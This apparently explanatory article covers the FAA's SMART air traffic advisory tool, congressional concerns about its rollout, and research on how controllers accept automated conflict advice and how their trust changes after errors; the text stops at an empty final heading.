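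Buckendorf thinks much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the system, and he has invited critics to look at it. A demonstration could correct the belief that SMART directs aircraft. It would do less for a controller who accepts that SMART doesn't direct aircraft but wants to know how often its recommendations are wrong, or who worries about what the agency will automate next.

In a letter of 9 October, members of Congress asked the Department of Transportation and the FAA to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wrote that, according to several sources they did not name, frontline safety staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all, and so had no time to learn how the system worked. They asked what training staff had received, how much weight controllers and traffic specialists should give the recommendations, and whether they could override one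 after local management had accepted it. They also raised the danger that overworked people would rely on the software too much.

Days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they wrote that frontline workers "apparently had little to no input" into the system's development. These claims come from the administration's political opponents, but the union's own statement is consistent with them on design and testing. The FAA had said at the launch that it would keep testing the system and training employees as it extended it.

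The dispute intensified in November. The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation but deployed the system nationwide on day 50. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had received no substantive information proving that the agency had validated it beforehand. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that they also cited accounts of possible retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. If the accounts are true, the retaliation would harm more than the employees concerned, because controllers in the British operations rooms learned a tool's weaknesses largely by talking openly about them.

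A failure that SMART did not cause also threatened its reputation. On 13 November, three days after the nationwide extension, a telecommunications breakdown stopped flights across the United States for nearly five hours. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a contractor's technician had forced through a change to a router on a faulty fibre line, which set off a flood of signals that shut the network down (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (AVweb, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*).

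The 24 Democrats nevertheless cited the breakdown in their letter about SMART as a reason public faith in the aviation system was already shaken. In Lee and See's review, plant operators' distrust of one faulty system did not spread to the others, but those operators had used all the systems and could tell them apart. A controller who has never used SMART has little to go on except the FAA's general record, so a failure in another FAA project could plausibly lower that controller's trust in SMART.

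MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford testified on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines, that SMART ran separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, and that controllers kept their authority over separation. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, replied in his prepared remarks that if SMART really left controllers' work unchanged, the aviation unions should be saying so too, but he was hearing the opposite from them. When another member pressed Bedford on which benchmarks would show whether SMART was ready to expand, he named none.

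The lawmakers asked in October whether the FAA records each recommendation and the decision to accept or override it. A log that also included the reasons for each refusal and a later judgement of whether the advice was sound would be far more informative than Delta's figure of 50 out of 58. If the agency ever offered controllers a similar tool for separating aircraft, they could use the log to judge it instead of relying on its reputation.

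## Why do controllers reject advice that is safe?

A logged refusal does not prove that the advice was bad. Suppose two airliners are on crossing tracks, and the software proposes turning the second one. The controller would rather have it descend, so she rejects the proposal, although both solutions are safe. If she remembers the proposed turn as a mistake, her confidence in the software drops even though it has not failed.

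Carl Westin studied this problem at Delft University of Technology with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn. In *Strategic Conformance* (2017), he uses the title phrase to mean how closely a machine's way of solving a problem appears to match the controller's own. He reports that controllers' resistance has stopped several attempts to introduce software that solves conflicts. Such software usually optimises something measurable, whereas controllers rely more on rules of thumb, such as putting aircraft on diverging courses. They also seldom use speed changes in en-route airspace. EUROCONTROL's CORA project tried to reduce this mismatch by building its software around solutions that groups of controllers preferred, but its suggestions could still differ from what an individual controller would have done.

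### Controllers' own solutions, replayed as machine advice

In a European research project called MUFASA, Hilburn, Westin and Borst avoided the difficulty by using no conflict-solving software. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland believed they were working with an automated adviser, but it replayed solutions that they or their colleagues had found earlier. Twelve worked en-route traffic, three were trainees close to qualifying and one worked in the tower. They had only two and a half years' experience on average.

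In the first week the controllers solved conflicts by hand. Each run lasted two minutes, with traffic moving at four times real speed, and contained one conflict planted among other aircraft. All the aircraft flew at the same height, so a controller could change only headings and speeds. When a controller clicked on an aircraft, a coloured ring around it showed which headings would lead to a conflict. The researchers used four basic traffic patterns and showed each one four times, rotating the map and renaming the waypoints so that the controllers would not recognise the repeats.

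Over the next two weeks the researchers converted the recorded solutions into resolution advisories. The same controllers then returned, and a beep and an orange mark on the ring now alerted them to a proposed solution. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject it, and if they rejected it they could solve the conflict their own way. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own solution to that traffic pattern. The other half repeated a colleague's solution, which used a different aircraft, kind of instruction or direction of turn. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way.

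| Measure | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Controllers also rated their agreement with their own solutions nearly half a standard deviation higher. The one-second difference in response time equals four seconds of traffic because the simulator ran faster than real time. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

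Westin describes 16 aided runs per controller, which would give 256 advisories in total, but he counts 512. Each controller may have done the runs twice, once with advisories that lapsed when the 15 seconds ran out and once with advisories that the software then carried out. Changing what happened at the time limit made no detectable difference.

All 512 advisories were safe, yet controllers rejected 175 of them. A controller who counted each rejection as the adviser's error would think the adviser was right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers did not ask controllers for such an estimate, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that controllers trust an adviser less when they disagree with its advice.

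Busy traffic raised acceptance about as much as familiarity did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advisories. If so, some of the extra acceptances are weak evidence that the controllers approved of the solutions.

Some solutions to the conflicts were also better than others, for instance because one turn meant a shorter detour. If most controllers picked the better turn, the contrasting solutions would usually have been worse than their own. Some of the 18-point gap could then reflect the quality of the advice rather than its style, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

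### Why would anyone reject their own solution?

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that reproduced their own work, or 25%. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61, or 23.8%.) They might have changed their minds between the first week and the last, distrusted anything that came from a machine, or misread what the display was proposing. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested all three explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine trainees and five experienced controllers.

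All 14 controllers solved the same conflict four times without knowing it was the same one. Two aircraft approached at a right angle, a geometry the researchers chose because it has no obvious solution. Seven controllers regularly turned one aircraft behind the other, four regularly turned one in front, and three did each twice. But only three of the 14 regularly turned the same aircraft to the right. In his thesis, Westin concludes that controllers repeat the broad plan and vary the details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees.

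A replay reproduces the details of one past choice, so a controller who varies her solutions may reject her own. If she uses her favourite solution three times in four and another one the rest of the time, a replay will differ from her choice today 37.5% of the time. If she rejects mismatched solutions as often as the Shannon controllers rejected their colleagues' (43%), she will reject about 16% of her own replays from inconsistency alone. That would account for roughly two-thirds of the quarter of replays that controllers rejected. The three-in-four figure is only illustrative, but the estimate makes inconsistency a strong candidate explanation.

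Some of the Shannon replays may also have differed from the controllers' own solutions. According to the Swedish follow-up paper, the earlier set mixed exact replays with averages of a controller's several solutions. A controller who twice turned an aircraft 10 degrees and twice turned it 30 might not recognise a 20-degree turn as her own. Westin expected controllers to reject unfamiliar advice quickly, but the response times showed that they rejected their own solutions faster. He thinks they no longer preferred some of those solutions by the last week.

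To test for bias against a machine source, the researchers gave the five experienced controllers the same solutions in two sessions. They told the controllers that an air traffic controller had made all the suggestions in one session and that automation had generated them in the other. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so neither the label nor the match with their own style could make much difference. The one rejected advisory was a controller's own solution, labeled as automated.

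The controllers' opinions did differ slightly by label. They compared the two sources by marking a line that ran from one to the other. On average, they leaned 19% towards the human on whose solutions were more like their own, about 7% towards the human on safety, and 11% towards the automation on riskiness. Two of the five marked the midpoint throughout, so the whole preference comes from the other three. It is odd that they perceived a difference between identical solutions, but with so few participants the result cannot explain what happened at Shannon.

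Two of the five also agreed that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One controller said there had been no reason to distrust the suggestions. An accepted advisory is therefore not always one the controller agreed with, just as a rejected advisory is not always unsafe.

Half the time, the nine trainees saw the ring from the Shannon experiment, which shows the blocked headings at the aircraft's current speed. The rest of the time, they saw a fuller diagram that shows the blocked headings at every speed the aircraft could fly, which makes it easier to tell which other aircraft is causing the conflict. They preferred the fuller diagram and felt they understood the solutions better with it, but it did not change how many they accepted. They accepted 77.8% of the advisories in their own style and 66.7% of the others, a difference of two advisories out of 36 that was not statistically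 significant. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports no significant effect.

### MAHALO

Replays show what would happen if software imitated a controller perfectly. The European MAHALO project tried to build such software. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Excluding two with faulty data left 18 Italians with an average of 21 years' experience and 14 Swedes with an average of about 17. These controllers were far more experienced than those at Shannon.

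Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six versions of six traffic scenes. The team then prepared advice of three kinds:

- The group model learned from the solutions of many controllers. It was a neural network of the kind used to recognise images, and its input was a small picture of the diagram of blocked headings. It had to predict which aircraft the controllers would turn, in which direction, and by how much to the nearest five-degree band. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions and the Swedish one from 1,296, including the Italian data.
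- The personal models were supposed to work in the same way for each individual, but one person's solutions were too few for stable learning. The researchers instead looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and wrote the personal advice from those.
- The optimised model ignored controllers' preferences. It used an established formula that treats aircraft like electric charges, so that other traffic repels an aircraft and its destination attracts it. A learning program adjusted how early the formula acted and how much space it left, aiming to prevent losses of separation with the smallest detours.

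The personal advice, which mattered most to the question, did not come from machine learning. However, the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which a separate network trained on each of twelve novices predicted that person's choices better than one network trained on all twelve. The separate networks did best for the most consistent novices.

The controllers in Italy returned after six weeks and those in Sweden after four. A software agent now did the routine work of the sector, and the controllers had to respond to its advice on two conflicts, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134. They faced each conflict nine times, once for every combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency, meaning how much the display explained the advice. The lowest level showed only a line with the new heading. The middle level added the diagram of blocked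 headings, and the highest added a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass. A controller could take the advice as given, alter the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its height instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright and deal with the other aircraft.

| Simulation and conflict | Agreement ratings | Average change to the advised passing distance |
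|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised above personal and group | 0.54 miles for optimised, 1.62 for personal, 1.52 for group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised above group | 0.70 miles for personal, 1.45 for group, 2.02 for optimised |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group above optimised | Largest for optimised |

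Personal advice imitates the controller's own solutions, but that was not always enough to win controllers over. In Sweden it did well in both conflicts, and in the 68-degree one controllers also responded to it faster than to group advice. In Italy it did worse than the optimised advice in one conflict and had no overall advantage in the other. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results support that only for Sweden.

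The personal models may not have matched the controllers closely. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, with only the heading line on display, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of solving it than the advice modelled on them. Each personal model was based on six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned, which way, and how much room they left. The experiment therefore tested imperfect models of the controllers, and its mixed results do not show that accurate models would fail.

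The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the run, asked for a turn of about 15 degrees and aimed to have the aircraft pass about 7 miles apart. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for over 10 miles. The controllers tended to fall into two groups by how much space they had left between aircraft in the conflicts they solved by hand. The researchers split them into the half whose habits were closer to the optimised distance and the half whose habits were further from it.

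Controllers in the closer half mostly liked the optimised advice better and changed it less. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the full explanation shown, their median change to the passing distance was zero, compared with 2.57 miles in the other half. In the matching Swedish conflict, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles, and both halves brought the aircraft closer together than the software had proposed. This is probably the project's most useful finding, because controllers' preferred passing distance can be measured and advice could follow it.

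This result also comes from a comparison the researchers thought of after seeing the data. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four country-and-conflict pairs gave 84 possible comparisons, and about four would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Eleven did, and ten of those favoured the closer half. That is more than chance would predict, but the measures overlap and another experiment would have to confirm the result.

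Showing more of the reasoning had no overall effect on any measure, and when responses did change, they tended to get worse. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. The researchers attribute the fall to controllers being able to read the intended distance and see at once that it wasn't the one they would choose. On this account, the extra information worked properly even when it lowered acceptance, because it helped controllers judge whether a solution suited them.

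### Should software imitate the controller?

The best argument for imitation is that familiar advice could help controllers accept a new tool in the first months, when they may not trust a tool they haven't used or use a tool they don't trust. In 2015 the MUFASA researchers hypothesized that software could start by copying a controller's style and then gradually move to better solutions, acting almost as a trainer. But controllers learn a tool's weaknesses by watching it, and some of that knowledge would go out of date as the tool changed its style.

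Imitating the controller does not make the advice more accurate. Westin does not expect personalised solutions to be better than the controller's own, and he expects any gain to come from controllers using the tool more. He also considers it an ethical problem that personalisation can raise acceptance and trust whatever the system's actual reliability. Controllers would then trust advice according to how familiar it looks, which is a poor guide to whether it will keep the aircraft apart.

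A system that copies a controller can also copy her mistakes. Suppose she would choose an unsafe solution in 2 conflicts out of 1,000. A perfect copy would propose the same two solutions, and she would accept them because they look right to her. Now suppose an independent program is wrong in 5 conflicts out of 1,000, and its errors are unrelated to hers. Both would be wrong in only about 1 conflict in 100,000. In nearly all the conflicts she got wrong, the program would disagree with her, which would give her a reason to look again. The less accurate program would therefore be the better check, as long as she treated disagreement as a warning and not as further evidence that the program is unreliable.

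One option is to let controllers' preferences decide only between safe solutions. The MAHALO researchers suggest a system that optimises the traffic but lets controllers adjust some settings, starting with passing distance. A controller who prefers 10 miles could choose 10, but no setting could go below the 5-mile minimum. This removes the most serious objection, but for the two airliners crossing at a right angle, passing 10 miles apart instead of 7 would add about 4 miles to the second one's route. In a crowded sector, the extra spacing could also get in the way of other aircraft.

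No one has tested how well controllers would catch a dangerous suggestion that matches their own style. Every advisory in the replay experiments solved its conflict, and MAHALO varied the style of the advice and the amount of explanation but not whether the advice was safe. An experimenter could test this by including a few unsafe advisories, half of them resembling what the controller usually does, and counting how many of each kind the controller accepts.

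A tactical controller often works with a planner, and the two hand tasks back and forth, so each needs to understand what the other is doing and why. Training therefore tries to make their styles more alike, and software that reinforced each person's habits would work against this. Advice in the style of the whole group would avoid the problem, but the Swedish controllers rated group advice lowest of all in the 68-degree conflict. Westin also suggests showing controllers which headings and speeds are safe, alongside any advice, so that each can choose a solution without the software having to predict it.

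## How does trust change after a wrong recommendation?

In Westin's replay experiments, every advisory solved its conflict, so the experiments did not test how controllers' trust changes after a real error. Researchers have studied trust after errors mainly with people who are not controllers, doing tasks such as running a simulated factory or spotting a person in a drone photograph. In these experiments, trust usually grows slowly while a machine works, drops after a failure, and takes longer to return than it took to fall.

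### Ratings after every trial

Lee and Moray published the classic experiment in 1992. It used a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, like the one in Lee's thesis. Participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

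Lee and Moray could predict a trust rating from the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred, so trust partly carries over from one rating to the next. In his thesis, Lee found that a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continued. A single questionnaire at the end of a session would miss these changes.

Those participants saw only two faults. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) looked at what happens when errors are common. Their 75 participants, whose average age was 23, studied 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two pictures they had seen before, an automated aid suggested an answer, and they could switch. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each time, participants then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated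 their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

| Own first answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

It took about three right suggestions to make up for one wrong one, but the participants did not give up on the aid. Trust ended at an average of 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group, so it was higher in the groups with more reliable aids.

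Trust may recover only partly. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two construction-like tasks. Trust fell sharply when the robot failed. After it apologised and asked for a second chance, trust recovered by 44% in one task and 38% in the other. Participants' view of its communication improved most, while their view of its competence recovered only partly, which is reasonable because an apology isn't evidence of competence.

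Recovery also requires the person to see the tool succeed. In the picture experiment, participants learned the result of every trial, but a controller who rejects a sound turn and sends the aircraft down 1,000 feet instead never finds out that the turn would have worked. If an error makes her reject more advice, she sees fewer of the successes that could restore her trust.

Missing feedback can also keep trust too high. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-correct chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the always-wrong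 chatbot was at least as persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. If controllers behave the same way, a false alert will reduce their trust in a tool within minutes, but an inefficient solution will not reduce it unless they recognise the inefficiency.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the usual course into a formula. A person keeps two running totals, one for successes and one for failures:

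trust = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

Each correct output adds a fixed weight to the first total, and each error adds a fixed, usually larger, weight to the second. Both totals start above zero to represent what the person expected before using the tool. In the full model, the two totals define a probability distribution for trust, and the formula gives its average.

The weights in this example are invented. A controller starts with 6 in the success total and 4 in the failure total. A correct output adds 1 to the success total, and an error adds 5 to the failure total.

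| Stage | Successes | Failures | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| After ten correct outputs | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| After one error | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| After ten more correct outputs | 26 | 9 | 74% |

The first ten correct outputs raised trust by 20 points, one error lowered it by 16, and the next ten correct outputs raised it by 10. It would take 20 correct outputs after the error for trust to return to 80%.

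If an error weighed the same as a success, it would lower trust only from 80% to 76%, and four correct outputs would make up for it. The error would still move trust four times as far as another success would have, because a failure is more surprising when you expect the tool to be right 80% of the time. A larger drop after an error than rise after a success therefore does not prove that people overreact to errors. In the picture experiment, trust ended at about 71 on average. At that level, someone who weighed errors and successes equally would lose about 2.4 times as much trust after an error as they gained after a success. The measured ratios were 2.6 and 3.1 when the person's own answers were the same in both cases. The comparison is rough because trust varied during the session, but it suggests that much of the asymmetry there was ordinary learning.

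In the model, weighting errors more heavily has a lasting effect on trust. With the invented weights, trust in a tool that is right 95% of the time would settle at about 79%. If trust is read as an expected success rate, the controller would underestimate the tool by about 16 percentage points no matter how long she used it.

### How well the model fits individuals

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who controlled simulated drones while a detector warned them of possible threats in the drones' photographs. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used a person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that and the data from the other 38 people to predict that person's remaining ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 10 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and about 14 for a third model. Guo and Yang had simplified the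 other two models to use only the detector's record of successes and failures, so the originals might have done better.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, repeated the exercise with 130 people and a less accurate detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. They sorted the participants by their average trust and by how well the model fitted them. The model matched the ratings of 91 participants to within about 6 points. Another 25, the "disbelievers", reported low trust throughout. The remaining 14, the "oscillators", swung so widely that the model missed by 24 points. The good fit in the largest group is partly a product of the sorting. Chung and Yang also refitted the model after every rating, which made prediction easier, but it still failed for the oscillators, about one person in nine.

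In the largest group, the estimated weight averaged 1.9 for a failure and 2.2 for a success. Among the disbelievers, it averaged 6.5 for a failure and 0.4 for a success. The heavier weighting of failures in this experiment therefore came mainly from the people who distrusted the detector all along. A few extreme individuals can distort averages like these, so these results don't show that most people weigh failures and successes equally, but clearly not everyone weighs failures more heavily.

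Disbelievers were also more confident in their own performance after the session, scoring 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for the largest group. Working controllers have good reason to be confident in their own skill, so the pattern might be more common among them than among these participants, who averaged 23 years old and had practised the task for 38 trials.

The model also assumes that a tool's reliability stays constant and that the user learns at once whether each output was a success or a failure, but a safe, inefficient advisory is neither. If engineers fix a fault overnight, the old failures still count in the model and hold down the controller's trust until she has seen enough correct outputs.

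### What makes the drop bigger or smaller

In the model, an early error lowers trust more because there is less history to offset it. With the invented weights, an error on the first output would lower trust from 60% to 40%, while the same error after 100 correct outputs would lower it from 96% to 92%. Guo and Yang report that most participants' ratings varied at first and then settled, and they suggest that a first failure may cause a substantial drop while a later one may not. But they did not compare people who saw an error early with people who saw it late, and Lee and Moray's participants still reacted strongly to a fault on trial 40.

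The model also predicts that the timing of an error doesn't affect the final level of trust. After twenty correct outputs and one error, trust is 74% whether the error came first or last. This seems implausible in a real control room, where a controller who stops using an optional tool after an early error would never see the twenty correct outputs.

The difficulty of the case may also matter. In the picture experiment, trust fell 5.0 points when the aid led people to abandon a right answer and 4.2 points when their own answer had also been wrong, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Trust rose more when the aid was right and the person had been wrong (1.9 points) than when both had been right (1.2), and this difference was clear. People seem to judge the aid partly against what they could have done alone. This could reduce trust in the tools that would help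 controllers most. A program whose errors differ from the controller's own is a good check on her, but it will sometimes be wrong in cases she finds easy, and those errors will look foolish.

The loss of trust also depended on the outcome. When the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points if the person stuck to a right answer and by 5.0 if they gave in. The suggestion was equally wrong both times, so a rational judge would have lowered their trust equally. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Another possible explanation is that people are more likely to give in when they already trust the aid, and high trust has further to fall.

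If controllers judge advice by its outcome, they will forgive a wrong advisory that they caught more readily than one that they followed into a loss of separation, although both errors are equally strong evidence about the software's quality. But an error they catch can still reduce their trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, review findings that even small errors with no effect on performance can greatly reduce trust. They also report that operators who are already overloaded are more likely to stop using automation when its mistakes add to their work. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which people lost trust in algorithms after errors of any severity.

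There is less evidence about repeated errors of the same kind. In the picture experiment, each error reduced trust by about as much in the 70% group, which saw 12 errors, as in the 90% group, which saw 4. But those errors followed no pattern that participants could learn. Controllers who have learned when a probe is unreliable, such as when a clearance has not been typed in, may blame a failure on that situation instead of on the tool.

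How far trust falls after a wrong recommendation may depend on whether the controller understands why it was wrong. Balfe and colleagues studied trust among experienced railway signallers at four British signalling centres, whose work is closer to air traffic control than students' laboratory tasks are. Software called Automatic Route Setting set most of the train routes, and the signallers monitored it and stepped in when they expected it to do something unhelpful. It did not show which route it would set next, so they had to predict this from experience. The researchers observed the signallers for 90 minutes and gave them a questionnaire. Understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of trust, ahead of reliability and competence, which laboratory studies usually put first. One reason may be that railway software must be very reliable before it is installed, so differences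 in reliability are smaller and affect trust less. The questionnaire measured trust once, not before and after an error, so it only indirectly supports the idea that understanding limits the loss of trust.

### Abandoning the adviser

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm, and traced much of it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer who had to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on their own estimates or the model's for ten more students.

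Across five studies with more than 2,300 people, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen a model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat a human. They attribute this to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Participants in these studies faced an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a controller can accept one resolution advisory and reject the next. A prediction of a student's exact rank is also nearly always wrong by some amount, so participants who watched the model work saw it err repeatedly, whereas most outputs of an air traffic tool are right. These differences should make aversion weaker among controllers, but expertise could make it stronger. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew the subject relied less on a formula's forecasts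 and did worse as a result.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people may be harder on machines than on people because they expect too much accuracy to begin with and doubt that an algorithm learns from its mistakes. The first reason fits the controllers in EUROCONTROL's trials who wanted a tool to be right at least 99.95% of the time, because Balfe and colleagues report that trust falls furthest among people with high expectations. The doubt about learning is often correct, which justifies some of the extra loss of trust in machines. A rule-based conflict probe will make the same error in the same situation until an engineer changes it, while a colleague who forgets a climbing aircraft will probably be more careful next week.

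The 2015 paper studied the effect of seeing an algorithm err, as Logg (2019) points out, though later writers often cited it as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general. Her own research is the usual reference for the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people lean towards algorithmic advice. The two findings are compatible, since people can favour an algorithm at first and trust it less after its first mistakes.

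The newest evidence goes further against a general aversion. In the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time, although they received feedback on errors. Being always right, rather than right half the time, also helped the chatbot more than the human. But this wider gap could mean that errors hurt the chatbot more. The participants had little skill of their own to rely on. In a trial run, students had answered the two-choice questions correctly 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Someone who can only guess loses little by continuing to follow a faulty adviser, whereas a controller can usually solve the conflict herself.

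All these experiments support the claim that visible errors lower reliance. They don't show whether the same error lowers reliance on a machine more than on a person, and none of them tested controllers. The effect can be reduced fairly easily, at least in forecasting tasks. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

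### Does distrust spread?

Controllers use several tools, and one tool may have several functions. In the plant experiments that Lee and See reviewed, distrust did not spread from the system that had failed to other systems. It seems to spread more easily between functions of a single machine. Operators in another simulated plant who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted its other function less.

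Suppose a tool gives ten correct advisories, all for level traffic, and then a wrong one for a climbing aircraft. With the invented weights, a controller who keeps a single running tally now has 64% trust in the tool for all traffic. A controller who keeps a separate tally for each kind of traffic still has 80% trust in it for level traffic, but only 40% for climbing traffic. If the tool is weak on climbs, the second controller is better informed.

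Judging each tool only by its own record is sometimes a mistake, because some tools share a cause of error. A wrong wind forecast can mislead both a conflict probe and an arrival sequencing tool, so a controller who sees one of them make such an error has good reason to doubt the other that day. She has much less reason to doubt the conflict alert, which predicts only two minutes ahead, so the same wind error has little time to grow.

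In EUROCONTROL's trials, controllers warned that one distrusted tool lowers the rating of a whole system. This is the closest thing to evidence from working controllers, but it is an opinion about questionnaires, not a measurement of behaviour.

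## How well do controllers work when the advice may be wrong?

Trust ratings do not show whether a faulty tool makes traffic less safe, so researchers have participants control simulated traffic with a tool that fails on some conflicts. They then measure how many conflicts the participants catch and how long it takes them.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with a conflict-detection aid. They simulated "Free Flight", a proposal under which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and keep themselves apart. Controllers would manage the flow of traffic and step in only if the spacing fell below a set value. In one experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the other the aid was inaccurate, and controllers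 were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

Controllers did better on that conflict without help, so they were able to find it, and the aid must have changed how they worked. Two possible explanations are complacency and automation bias. Complacency is checking a tool too little because it usually works, so the controller might not have looked at that part of the screen. Automation bias is letting the tool's output replace one's own judgement. A biased controller may act on a wrong recommendation, or look at two converging aircraft and decide they are safe because the aid has not flagged them.

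Free Flight may have made the problem worse. In an ordinary sector, controllers know roughly where most aircraft are going because they issued the clearances, and they can use that knowledge to look for conflicts when a tool gives no alert. When pilots choose their own routes, controllers have much less information to check the tool against.

### Misses and false alerts

The kind of error may matter as much as the number of errors. In Rovira and Parasuraman's *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (2007), controllers handled both ordinary traffic and aircraft that kept themselves apart. They detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. With an imperfect aid they did significantly worse, and an aid prone to missing conflicts seemed to do more harm than one prone to false alerts, though the difference was only marginal.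 Their trust ratings did not differ, but with the imperfect aid they felt more confident that they could manage without it. Lee's work suggests that people use a tool when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. If so, these controllers had more reason to stop using the imperfect aid, even though their trust ratings had not changed.

The same two researchers published another comparison with certified controllers in 2010. *Separation Management*, a review for the FAA by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), used it to compare two imperfect aids with working by hand. For every three real conflicts, one aid missed one, while the other flagged all three but added a false alert. Each made one mistake per three conflicts, but their reliability is 67% and 75% respectively because the false alert counts as a fourth case.

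Rein and colleagues measured the benefit of an aid in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely performance varies. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one. The aid that missed conflicts improved performance by 0.07, hardly better than no aid, while the aid that gave false alerts improved it by 0.49. If performance follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.49 would lift an average controller above about 69% of those working without help.

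A likely reason is that a false alert points the controller to a pair of aircraft. She checks them, sees that they will pass safely and loses a few seconds. When the system misses a conflict, she has to find it herself while doing the rest of her work.

People who monitor other kinds of automation show the same weakness. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants watched several automated displays at once, each 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when they were busier. They looked at all the displays about equally, although ideally they would have spent more time on the one that failed in 30% of cases. They were about as good at spotting failures on the worst display as on the best. The participants had no training in air traffic control,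 but a controller using several tools has to divide attention in a similar way.

### Wrong solutions

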